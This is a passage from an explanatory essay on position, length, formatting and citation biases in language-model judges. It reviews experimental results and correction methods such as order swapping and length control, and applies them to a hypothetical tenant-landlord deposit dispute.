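The direction of a model judge's position bias can change with the task. Shi and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost balanced on MT-Bench, with a preference fairness of 0.01, but favoured the second slot on DevBench, at 0.22. GPT-4 scored 0.02 on MT-Bench and −0.13 on DevBench, where it leaned towards the first slot. A vendor's test on customer-service answers would therefore be weak evidence of which party gains in a tenancy case.

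The quality of the texts can also affect which position a model favours. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, models favoured the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. The quality level at which the preference switched varied by model. With résumés in four quality tiers, Llama 3 8B favoured the first candidate in the top two tiers, while GPT-4o-mini did so only in the top one. If this holds for disputes, coming second could help a party when both submissions are weak.

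The researchers suggest that models compare each option with an implicit standard learned in training, and that order exaggerates the result. They concede that this doesn't explain why GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle of three options. They also propose using the direction of the bias as a clue to quality, with a strong preference for the first option suggesting that both are good. That would be risky in a dispute, because the prompt's layout alone can change the direction of the bias.

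Zarei and colleagues showed this by placing the source article before the two summaries in half the runs and after them in the other half. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the same slot in both orders.

| Judge | Article before: first slot twice | Article before: second slot twice | Article after: first slot twice | Article after: second slot twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
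| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7% | 17.3% | 10.2% | 35.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 40.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3% | 5.9% | 11.3% | 12.3% |

In seven of the eight combinations, the judge favoured the summary next to the article, which was the first summary when the article came before them and the second when it came after. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with the article first, and GPT-OSS-120b was nearly balanced with the article last. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed the most. It almost never chose the second slot twice when the article came first, but did so in a quarter of pairs when the article came last.

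In the deposit dispute, the lease could have the same role as the article. A prompt that gives the lease, then the tenant's submission, then the landlord's puts the tenant's submission next to the lease. Moving the lease to the end puts the landlord's next to it instead. Placing the lease between the two submissions would put both next to it, but Zarei and colleagues tested only the two layouts in the table, so the effect of that arrangement is unknown. Whichever layout is used, a swap test should leave the lease where it is and exchange only the submissions.

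No layout was best for every judge. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini gave fewer contradictory judgments when the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave more, and GPT-OSS-120b gave about as many.

### Why judges favour a slot

One proposed cause of position bias is causal attention, which most language models use. When a model with causal attention processes a word, it can draw on earlier words but not later ones, so text near the start can influence how the model processes everything after it. Zarei and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues (2025) which found that causal attention favours earlier positions. According to an MIT News report on MIT research into the cause of position bias, models overemphasise the beginning or end of a document or conversation and neglect the middle. In other experiments, models also used information best when it was at the start or end of a long prompt.

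These mechanisms may well contribute, but they do not predict the effect of moving the article. If earlier text had a fixed advantage, the first summary would have won under both layouts. If the start and end had the advantage, the summary beside the article should have done badly, since it was the middle of the three texts, but judges usually favoured it. However, the prompts were fairly short, with one news article and two summaries a tenth of its length. A judge reading hundreds of pages of exhibits might be much more likely to neglect the middle.

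Yin and colleagues distinguish attention to certain parts of a prompt from a preference for the first or second option in a list. This seems right, because a model can retrieve every fact from both submissions and still favour the one shown first.

Models may also favor a submission because it is labeled "A" or "B". Labruna and colleagues describe earlier research on multiple-choice questions, which concluded that a preference for certain answer letters caused most of the inconsistency in models' answers and that position mattered less. Soumik cites a benchmark on which eight of nine judges tended to answer "A" regardless of the texts.

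The article experiment partly separates the effect of the letter from the effect of position. The first summary was always "A" and the second always "B", wherever the article was placed. A constant bias toward the letter "A" therefore can't explain why three of the four judges switched from favouring A to favouring B, though it could still add to the bias under one layout and reduce it under the other.

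Names can bias a model's choice, as letter labels can. Yin and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, with the résumés and their order balanced across the two names. Calling the parties "tenant" and "landlord" removes the risk of bias from personal names.

Most of the evidence fits the explanation that judges rely on order when they have trouble telling which text is better. This explains why position bias was nearly absent when the Italian questions came with their passages and grew when they didn't. Zarei and colleagues found further support when they asked judges for a separate verdict on each of four criteria, with ties allowed. Across the judges and layouts, median disagreement between the two orders was 43% on which summary was more informative, 15% on factual consistency, 10% on coherence and 4% on fluency. Judges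 often called a tie on coherence and fluency. On informativeness, they had to weigh one set of facts against another, and they more often picked a winner that changed with the order.

Deciding whose account of the stain is better supported is much more like the informativeness question than the fluency one. The fallback explanation explains only when order matters, not which slot a judge will fall back on, and the cause of the pull towards the source article is unclear.

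### Judging in both orders

Running the dispute once in each order takes only one extra run and doesn't require knowing what causes the bias. If the tenant wins in both orders, order did not produce the result, at least with that judge and prompt. If the winner changes, another run in a random order would not remove the bias. Yin and colleagues point out that randomising the order randomises who benefits from it. Over a thousand disputes, random ordering treats tenants and landlords evenly as groups, but it does not help a tenant who lost because their submission came second.

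Averaging the results from both orders has a similar limit. If a judge always chooses the submission shown first, each submission wins once, and the average is 50–50 whether the judge is otherwise indifferent or has a slight preference that the order bias hides.

Verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped seem to be consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues took groups of three summaries in which the judge had chosen the same winner in both orders for every pair, and checked for cycles, in which the judge prefers the first summary to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Cycles occurred in at most 1.7% of these groups. However, the number of qualifying groups was small, as low as 117 out of 800 for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first.

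One result appears to count against swapping. Soumik tested swapping on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Treating disagreement between the two orders as a tie reduced accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 11.1 points (GPT-4o). Soumik recommends against swapping on such material.

That recommendation doesn't carry over to disputes, because LLMBar's scoring almost guarantees the loss. LLMBar has no correct ties, so when the judge's verdict changes after the swap, the rule records a tie that is wrong even if the original verdict was right. Apart from random differences between runs, swapping can therefore only remove correct answers. On the MT-Bench sample, where human raters had called 97 of 400 pairs a tie, the same rule raised agreement with them by 0.7 to 4.7 points.

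The fall in LLMBar accuracy reflects correct verdicts that the judge could not repeat when the submissions were shown in the other order. Anyone deciding a dispute should want this information, because it helps them decide how far to trust a verdict. When the two orders produce different verdicts, it would be wrong to report that both parties had equally good cases.

Repeating each order several times gives more detail. Yin and colleagues recommend doing this at a higher temperature, because at temperature 0 a small order effect can hide a preference completely. Suppose the landlord wins 19 of 20 runs when shown first and 9 of 20 when shown second. The judge clearly leans towards the first slot, since the landlord's share falls from 95% to 45%. It also leans towards the landlord, who won 28 of 40 runs overall, a split this uneven being less than 2% likely if each run were a fair coin toss.

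Running the comparison more times shows more clearly which submission the judge leans towards, but doesn't make the judge right. Some newer models don't let the user set the temperature, although GPT-5-mini, which is one of them, still varies enough between identical calls for repetition to be useful.

### Allowing ties and judging criterion by criterion

Letting judges call a tie often doesn't reduce order bias on its own, though it should if judges use order as a fallback. When Zarei and colleagues added "Equal" to the plain prompt, total order disagreement rose in six of eight combinations of judge and layout.

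A combination of changes worked better. The judge first wrote a separate assessment of each summary on the four criteria, without naming a winner. It was then given both assessments and compared the summaries on each criterion, with "Equal" as a possible answer. The assessments could not depend on the order of the pair because the judge saw only one summary at a time, and the researchers used the same assessments for both orders.

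This cut total order disagreement by 44% to 65% compared with criterion-by-criterion judging that had neither the assessments nor the tie option. Under forced choice, that method usually made judges less consistent than the plain prompt did, so the next table compares the full combination with the plain forced-choice prompt. "Consistent winner" is the share of pairs in which the same summary won in both orders.

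| Judge and position of article | Disagreement, plain prompt | Disagreement, combination | Consistent winner, plain prompt | Consistent winner, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before | 28.0% | 36.0% | 72.0% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 45.9% | 36.4% | 54.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, before | 27.1% | 18.2% | 72.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, after | 48.6% | 27.8% | 51.4% | 13.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b, before | 25.2% | 11.4% | 74.8% | 25.0% |
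| GPT-OSS-120b, after | 23.7% | 12.1% | 76.3% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, before | 53.2% | 18.1% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, after | 32.7% | 13.0% | 67.3% | 29.2% |

Disagreement still fell in seven of the eight rows and rose in one. The comparison is rough because the plain prompt produced one overall verdict per pair, while the combination produced four verdicts on separate criteria.

The last column shows the drawback of the combination, which produced a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and a tie in both orders in 51% to 67%. When GPT-4o-mini named a winner in both orders, it picked different winners 42% to 51% of the time, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

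Many ties may be the right result when summaries hardly differ. In the deposit dispute, a tie on the stain would mean that neither party had shown when it appeared, which is arguably an accurate reading of the evidence. Forcing a choice between the parties would hide that uncertainty. Someone still has to end up with the $850, and a rule on who bears the burden of proof can settle that, provided that the people running the process choose the rule before they see the verdict.

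The criteria would also need to change, because fluency should not affect who keeps a deposit. Better criteria would be whether the stain appeared during the tenancy, whether the marks on the walls exceed ordinary wear, and whether the evidence supports each sum. Nobody has shown that the improvement with summaries carries over to questions like these.

Asking for more reasoning is not a dependable substitute. Soumik combined swapping with scored criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and counted ties on MT-Bench after merging the two orders. Compared with swapping alone, the share of ties fell from 33% to 12% for Claude Sonnet 4, but stayed the same or rose for the other four judges. Even Claude's improvement is ambiguous, because step-by-step reasoning without swapping had already reduced its ties from 24% to 4%. It may simply have become more likely to name a winner.

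### Estimating the order effect across many cases

With enough comparisons, a statistical model can estimate how much a judge favours a slot and subtract it. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a standard model of paired comparisons with an extra term for order:

log(p/(1 − p)) = sᵢ − sⱼ + a·b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers text i to text j, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores the judge implicitly gives the two texts. The value of a is +1 when i comes first and −1 when it comes second. Each judge has a single order effect b, which is positive if the judge favours the first slot and negative if it favours the second.

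Suppose a judge picks the landlord in 80% of runs when the landlord comes first and in 40% when the landlord comes second. The log-odds of picking the landlord are 1.39 in the first case and −0.41 in the second. Half their sum, 0.49, is the landlord's lead in score. Half their difference, 0.90, is b, the advantage of coming first. Removing b leaves a probability of about 62% for the landlord, close to the simple average of 60%.

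The two methods give different results when the order effect is large. If a text wins 99% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, the average is 64.5%, but the model gives 87%. Averaging always pulls the result towards 50%, and the model corrects this if its formula describes the judge well. For this reason, Cai and colleagues argue against fitting scores to order-averaged data. They collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, in both orders, and report that their method stays reliable when some texts appear first more often than others. The method suits chatbot rankings, where each chatbot takes part in many comparisons and a small distortion in the averages could change the ranking.

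A single dispute gives the model very little data. If the judge picks whichever party comes first in both orders, a large enough b can account for both verdicts perfectly, whatever the difference between the tenant's score and the landlord's, so the data contain no information about who should win. Running the same dispute many times would help, but only by measuring the judge's lean more precisely, as in the repeated runs above.

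Using a value of b estimated from other cases is unsafe. The model assumes that each judge has one order effect, but in the experiments with articles, résumés and software tasks, the effect changed in size and sometimes in direction with the layout, the quality of the texts and the task. An average correction could therefore be too large for a particular dispute, or in the wrong direction.

An arbitration service could still use the model to audit thousands of decisions, as long as its prompts had a common layout and it ran disputes in both orders. Chatbots appear repeatedly in comparisons, which can help to separate their quality from the effect of position, but most tenants and landlords appear in just one dispute. If the service always showed the claimant first, the model's results could not show whether the judge favoured the first slot or the claimants had better cases.

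### Telling the judge to ignore order

The simplest correction, telling the judge in the prompt not to let order influence it, is also the least reliable. This instruction did not prevent order effects in Wang and colleagues' 2023 experiments, and similar instructions backfired in tests by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation.

The summary experiments suggest that a well-meant instruction can have unintended effects. In one comparison, Zarei and colleagues changed the plain prompt only by offering "Equal" as an answer, and neither version mentioned order. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never chose "Equal". Yet when the article came first, the share of its verdicts that went to the first slot rose from 76% to 85%, and its total order disagreement rose from 53% to 70%. When the article came last, GPT-4o-mini's share for the first slot rose from 37% to 60%, so it went from favouring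 the second summary to favouring the first.

A tester who adds an instruction about order therefore has a new prompt with an unknown bias, and needs to run the swap test again. *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for running such tests, has users calculate consistency separately for each combination of prompt template, model and thinking setting. If an instruction reduces the flip rate on a set of comparable disputes, there is no harm in keeping it, but each dispute still needs to be judged in both orders.

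## Handling submissions of unequal length

The landlord's submission is 800 words longer than the tenant's, and researchers use the term "length bias" for several different reasons a judge might prefer it. The judge may favor padding, such as the passages that restate the lease. It may favor specific detail, whether true or false. Or it may favor the more complete account, since the landlord mentions the move-in checklist and the tenant does not.

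Verbosity bias, the preference for padding, is always a fault, although preferring the more complete account is usually right. Preferring detail helps when the details are true and relevant, but a judge with only the two parties' word for them often can't tell whether they are.

### Padding and completeness

Soumik's padded and truncated pairs can distinguish a preference for padding from a preference for completeness. A judge that based its choice only on length would favour the longer text in both sets, while one that used only substance would favour it in the truncated pairs but call a tie or lean towards the shorter text in the padded ones.

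| Judge | Padded pairs: preference for the longer text | Truncated pairs: chose the complete text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

The middle column gives Soumik's bias score, which is positive when the judge prefers longer texts. One passage in Soumik's paper still describes all five models as preferring concise text, which contradicts these corrected figures.

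GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favored the longer text when the shorter one lacked content, but not when the extra length was filler. The other three judges rewarded filler, but length alone does not explain their choices. The longer text was about 2.7 times the length of the shorter one in both sets, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it every time when the shorter text lacked content and much less consistently when it didn't.

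With only 50 padded pairs, the scores have a margin of error of up to about 0.28. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores are too high for chance to explain, but Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs, which is weak evidence of a bias toward concise writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the padding, and padding written by people may have a different effect.

The prompt can also change the result. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Adding scored criteria and judging in both orders raised them to +0.28 and +0.14. Two of the five criteria were completeness and depth of reasoning, which may have led the judges to reward length. None of Soumik's strategies reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

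Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reported much more reassuring results in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, including all five of Soumik's, and found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge and 0.001 for Llama 3.3-70B.

Both results can be true because the two tests measure different things. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and ordinary chatbot answers, which differ in quality as well as length. A correlation near zero could mean that a judge ignores length, or that it rewards length in some comparisons and penalises it in others. Soumik held the content roughly constant, which makes a preference for padding much easier to detect. Soumik's test is therefore more relevant to the parts of the landlord's submission that only repeat earlier claims.

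A judge that dislikes padding can also make mistakes, such as ruling against a landlord with the stronger case because the landlord's submission is long-winded. A test that pads only the worse answer would miss this fault, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better answer in a separate set of comparisons.

### Why longer texts tend to win

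Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges reward length mainly because longer texts usually contain more information. They divide the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is to someone who already knows the question.

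Researchers tested the effect of length with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, comparing variants of GPT-4's answers with its ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times, which made them longer without adding information, won less than 50% of comparisons. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost most of the time. When the researchers asked for detailed answers, these won 66% of comparisons, while concise answers won 16%.

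Human raters had much the same preferences, choosing the detailed answers 62% of the time and the concise ones 11%. Much of a judge's apparent length bias may therefore be a preference that people share. The formula is an assumption, though. The experiments show only that both parts matter, not that they add up in this way.

If the account is right, pasting the same lease clause three times would probably not help the landlord. Repeating it in different words might, since Zheng and colleagues misled judges with lists that repeated points this way. Information mass also doesn't depend on truth, so "The tenant spilled red wine by the window on 3 March" is informative whether or not it happened.

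In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges prefer informative but wrong answers. The judges were models that process both images and text, and each compared two answers to a question about a picture. GPT-4o agreed with human raters 85.3% of the time when the raters preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of the time when they preferred the less informative one. Yet the judges often answered the same question correctly when asked it directly.

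Matching the lengths of the answers reduced GPT-4o's gap to 44.6 points, so most of the preference for detail did not depend on length. GPT-4o also labeled which answers were more informative, so its own preferences may have affected the labels. But the other three judges in this comparison still had large gaps of 34 to 40 points.

Zou and colleagues had the judge correct both answers against the picture, merge them into one reference text, and then compare the originals with it. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. In the deposit dispute, a judge could similarly check each claim against the checklist and the painter's invoice. That would help with the $700 for repainting, but neither document shows when the stain appeared.

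### Comparing texts of equal length

If length affects the verdict, one correction is to make the texts equally long, as Zarei and colleagues did with their news summaries. When the judges compared first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which they chose a winner. After every summary went through the length check, the longer one won about 57%. The average difference in length between winner and loser fell from 13 or 14 words to about one.

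The 74% reflects quality as well as length, because some of the short drafts were probably worse. Half of the drafts from one summariser, GLM-4.5-Air, were less than about a quarter of the target length, and a summary that short has to leave out a great deal. When the drafts were revised to equalise length, models with short drafts were also invited to add important details. The drop from 74% to 57% therefore reflects both the removal of a length advantage and improvements to the weaker summaries.

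One extra word is also unlikely to explain why judges still favoured the longer summary. Zarei and colleagues attribute the remaining preference mainly to content, and warn that summaries of equal length can contain different amounts of information.

Hu and colleagues also tested matched lengths, comparing each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word range. GPT-4's win rates were then within about one percentage point of the human raters' on average, compared with a gap of three to five points without matching. This suggests that matching lengths brings a judge's preferences closer to people's, at least for chatbot answers. A chatbot can write a new answer at any length, but the tenant and the landlord are limited to the facts they have.

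### Subtracting the effect of length

Another approach leaves the texts alone and corrects the results. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed it for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each chatbot's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline chatbot. They fit a regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. In simplified notation, it is

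log(p/(1 − p)) = q + φ × tanh(d/σ) + t

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers the chatbot's answer to the baseline's, q is the chatbot's advantage in quality, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the request. The middle term is the effect of length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference across requests, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function keeps its result between −1 and 1, so each extra word counts for less as the difference grows.

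To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate p. The result estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 equally difficult requests. Its answer is 200 words longer than the baseline's on 80 of them and 200 words shorter on the other 20. It wins 75% of the first group and 40% of the second, so its ordinary win rate is 68%.

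The standard deviation of the length difference is 160 words, so d/σ is 1.25 or −1.25, and tanh(d/σ) is 0.85 or −0.85. The chatbot's log-odds of winning are 1.10 when its answer is longer and −0.41 when it is shorter. Half their sum is q, 0.35, and half their difference, 0.75, divided by 0.85 gives a φ of about 0.89. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are 0.35, which is a win rate of about 59%. The chatbot is still better than the baseline, but nine points of its win rate came from writing longer answers.

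On the real benchmark, telling the baseline chatbot to be concise or verbose moved its ordinary win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Controlling for length also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

Length correction can go too far, however. Concise GPT-4 answers won 11% of comparisons with Hu and colleagues' human raters and 16% with the uncorrected judge, but their length-controlled win rate was 35%. The answers had probably lost content that readers wanted, and the correction gave them credit for being short. This is consistent with the improved rankings, because a method can rank dozens of chatbots roughly correctly and still be badly wrong about a particular comparison. Developers can also exploit the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024)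 reports that changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

Training a model to ignore length can bias it against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, whose scores developers use to train chatbots. An older one favoured long correct answers to mathematics problems. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that preference, penalised long correct answers and sometimes scored a shorter wrong answer higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) examines how correcting one bias can also strengthen another.

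#### Why the regression can't settle one dispute

The regression can separate length from quality on a leaderboard because it has a lot of data and answer lengths vary. It estimates about 1,200 values from more than 100,000 comparisons across 128 chatbots and 805 requests. Most chatbots write longer answers than the baseline on some requests and shorter ones on others.

The deposit dispute has only one difference in length, 800 words, so the standard deviation is zero and d/σ is undefined. Running the judge again doesn't help, because the landlord's submission is 800 words longer every time. Suppose the landlord wins 75% of runs, which is log-odds of 1.10. The landlord's case might account for all of that, but the verdicts would fit equally well if the case contributed −0.5 and the length 1.6. The landlord would then win only 38% of runs if the submissions were equally long.

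Using a φ estimated from other comparisons isn't safe either. Dubois and colleagues estimate it separately for each chatbot, so even on their benchmark no single value measures how much the judge favors length. A borrowed correction would also treat all of the landlord's extra words alike, although some restate the lease and others describe the signed checklist.

### What to do with two real submissions

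Someone with two real submissions can set a word limit, have a model trim the longer text, reduce both to lists of points, or leave them as they are.

#### Setting a word limit

A word limit lets the parties, who know the case best, decide what to cut from their own submissions. If the limit were 500 words, not counting exhibits, the landlord could cut its restatement of the lease and attach the checklist and the invoice as exhibits. The tenant's 300-word submission would already comply.

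A word limit that is too low could hurt the party with more to prove. The landlord has to justify three deductions, and at 300 words might have to leave out how the painter's price relates to the marks on the walls. Limits also favour people who write concisely. The tenant might treat 500 words as a target and add padding, so the instructions should say that a shorter submission is fine.

The length limit needs to be in place before anyone writes. If both submissions are already in, the fair way to introduce a limit is to let both parties file again. A party that uses a chatbot to shorten its text should check the result with a word counter, because the summarisers in Zarei and colleagues' experiment met their length target on the first draft only 7% to 60% of the time.

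#### Trimming by a model

A model can cut the landlord's submission to 300 words in seconds, but that would remove almost three-quarters of the text, and the model would be choosing what matters before the judge has read anything. It might drop the date on the invoice or change the meaning. For example, "The tenant signed a checklist that mentions no stain" could become "The tenant signed a checklist confirming there was no stain", a much stronger claim that a word count wouldn't catch. Zarei and colleagues make a similar point about their own procedure, which guarantees a summary's length but not that its meaning survives repeated revision.

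Lengthening the tenant's submission would be worse, because the model would have to invent facts or add padding to fill 800 words.

It is safer to have the model delete only repeated passages and leave every other sentence as the landlord wrote it. The landlord should be able to restore any deleted passage that was more than repetition, and the tenant should see the final version. The two texts would still differ in length, but more of the difference would be in substance.

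#### Extracting each side's points

A model or a neutral person could instead list the distinct points in each submission. This removes repetition and most of the difference in writing style. The tenant's list would have three points, one for each deduction. The landlord's would include the checklist, the invoice and the relevant lease clauses.

If the landlord has five real points and the tenant has three, giving each side the same number would mean dropping two of the landlord's or splitting the tenant's into fragments. It would be better to group the points by deduction and leave a blank where a party gives no answer. The judge could then see that the tenant has not responded to the checklist, which is relevant to the $850 for the carpet.

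A list can also make weak and strong points look alike. "No stain at move-in" and "stain present at move-in" each take one line, though the first is supported by a signed document and the second only by the tenant's word, so each entry should name its source. Even then, a list may lose the connections between facts, such as the order of events that makes an explanation believable. None of the experiments above tested lists like these on disputes, so the case for using them is based on reasoning rather than measured results.

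#### Leaving the length alone

Leaving both submissions as filed preserves all the evidence and avoids disputes about editing, but the landlord's repetition may influence the verdict. Telling the judge to ignore length is poor protection because, as Zou and colleagues point out, a judge can favour an informative but wrong answer even when both answers are the same length.

An evaluator can test whether the landlord's repetition matters by having the model judge the dispute as filed and again with only the repeated passages removed, several times with the submissions in each order. If the landlord wins about equally often either way, padding probably did not decide the result. If the landlord wins far less often after the cut, someone should check that the deleted passages were only repetition. If they were, the verdict on the shorter version is the fairer one.

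For a new dispute, a word limit that excludes exhibits seems best, because each party decides what to leave out. When submissions can't be refiled, it is less risky to remove only the repetition and compare the verdicts before and after than to force both texts to the same length.

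## Handling unequal writing skill and formatting

Even without its repetition, the landlord's submission would still have headings, formal language and references to the lease, all of which the tenant's lacks. Style bias is a preference for one format or manner of writing when the content is the same. In one comparison of chatbot answers, this bias was stronger than most judges' preferences on order or length. In a test on consumer complaints, style barely changed the average outcome but changed some individual decisions.

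### Headings and bullet points

On Soumik's style pairs, four of the five judges clearly favoured markdown over plain prose. The table shows the bias scores overall and for two of the five topics, where a positive score means the judge prefers markdown. It also shows the share of markdown choices on the 30 pairs that two people also read.

| Judge | All topics | Factual questions | Creative writing | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs |
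|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 | 53% |
| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

Soumik describes formatting as the strongest bias in every model, but Llama's preference for padding was slightly stronger. The comparison with order bias is based on the pairs of identical texts.

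The human figure has a margin of error of about 13 points, so people's true rate could be as high as 70%, close to Llama's 73%. But Llama's figure understates its preference for markdown, because Llama called a tie on about a quarter of the pairs, which neither person did, and chose markdown in 22 of the other 23.

Judges favoured markdown most for mathematics, coding and factual questions, where headings and lists may make an answer easier to follow. A dispute over three sums of money is probably closer to a factual question than to creative writing. But each topic had only ten questions.

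Formatting matters much less when one answer is clearly right. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave wrong solutions to mathematics problems a professional layout and left the right ones as plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%. Formatting could matter more in the deposit dispute, because nobody can check the history of the stain the way they can check a calculation.

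Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped somewhat in Soumik's tests, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's score to +0.60 and Claude's to +0.49. Removing the difference in formatting is simpler. An ordinary program can strip markup from both submissions without changing a word. For a new dispute, both parties could complete the same form, with separate boxes for the carpet, the repainting and the cleaning.

### One complaint in 36 styles

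Vocabulary, grammar and tone are harder to remove than headings. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) measured their effect on US consumers' complaints about financial companies. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, with instructions to keep all the facts. The styles combined two age groups, three kinds of place, two education levels and three levels of social status.

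Three systems then chose a remedy: no action, a correction without payment, or compensation. Two were the same GPT models, each judging its own rewrites. The third was Jev 1.13.0, a model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each remedy instead of text. Priest fixed the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints kept out of the exploratory work.

The models gave slightly more generous remedies when the writing style was typical of older, college-educated or better-off people. The largest gap in the rate of compensation was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles with GPT-4o-mini. Whether the writer sounded urban or rural made no detectable difference.

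Individual decisions were less consistent. GPT-4o-mini made different compensation decisions on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5-mini and 2.6% to 3.3% for Jev. The group gaps can be much smaller than these rates because a rewording that helps one complainant may hurt another, and these effects cancel out in the average.

The instability was also concentrated in certain complaints. GPT-4o-mini made the same compensation decision for all 36 versions in 85.4% of complaints. In the other 14.6%, two versions picked at random would disagree about 26% of the time (3.8 divided by 14.6).

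Most of this variation had little to do with sounding old, poor or educated. For Jev, style effects that appeared in both models' rewrites explained about 1.6% of the variation between versions of a complaint. Another 47% depended on which model rewrote the complaint, and much of the rest probably came from the wording of particular rewrites.

Priest also checked whether the systems responded to the facts. One edit added a documented bank error with a dollar loss to the complaint, and another made the problem the customer's own mistake. The gap in outcomes between these two edits was 49 times the largest style gap for GPT-4o-mini, 75 times for Jev and 387 times for GPT-5-mini.

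These results look far more reassuring than Soumik's, but the tasks were different. Soumik asked which of two equivalent texts was better, which leaves a judge little to go on except style. Priest asked what a single complaint deserved, with no opposing text. Priest also told the systems that only about 3% of complaints led to compensation, which may have limited how much style could change the compensation rate. In a dispute, the judge compares two texts, as in Soumik's test, but decides an outcome, as in Priest's, so neither figure applies directly to the tenant and the landlord.

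The 36 styles are also models' impressions of how groups write, and real complainants may differ more or less than these versions do.

### Citations, credentials and confidence

Some signs of good writing look like evidence. The landlord's references to the lease are evidence if the clauses exist and apply, but a judge may also give credit for citations that add nothing.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested this by inserting an invented source into one of two answers. The six judge models kept their original verdict in 66% (ChatGPT) to 87% (Claude-3.5) of cases. When they judged the unchanged answers again, they kept it in 86% to 93% of cases. The fair measure of the source's effect is the difference between the two rates, which was 24 points for ChatGPT and one point for GPT-4-Turbo. Invented quotations and book references influenced verdicts more than invented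 web addresses did.

Yin, Wu and colleagues tested the same idea on newer judges. They added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon only to the wrong answers. The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer with an ordinary prompt, with a warning about authority bias, and after reviewing its own verdict for that bias.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Warning in the prompt | Review of its own verdict |
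|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

With an ordinary prompt, Gemma did no better than chance. The warning worked better than the review for all three judges. In the reviews, a judge typically identified a citation as fake but still called its verdict unbiased, giving the answer's relevance to the question as the reason.

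This warning worked much better than warnings about order have, but the test may overstate its benefit. The citations always accompanied the wrong answer, so a judge that started discounting every citation would also have improved. In the deposit dispute, that judge might discount a genuine lease clause.

Citations can also lead models to misjudge a true claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, gave seven models single claims with and without a source. Adding a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points, and even real citations raised it in six of the seven models. Legal claims were the least affected, and the journal's prestige made almost no difference.

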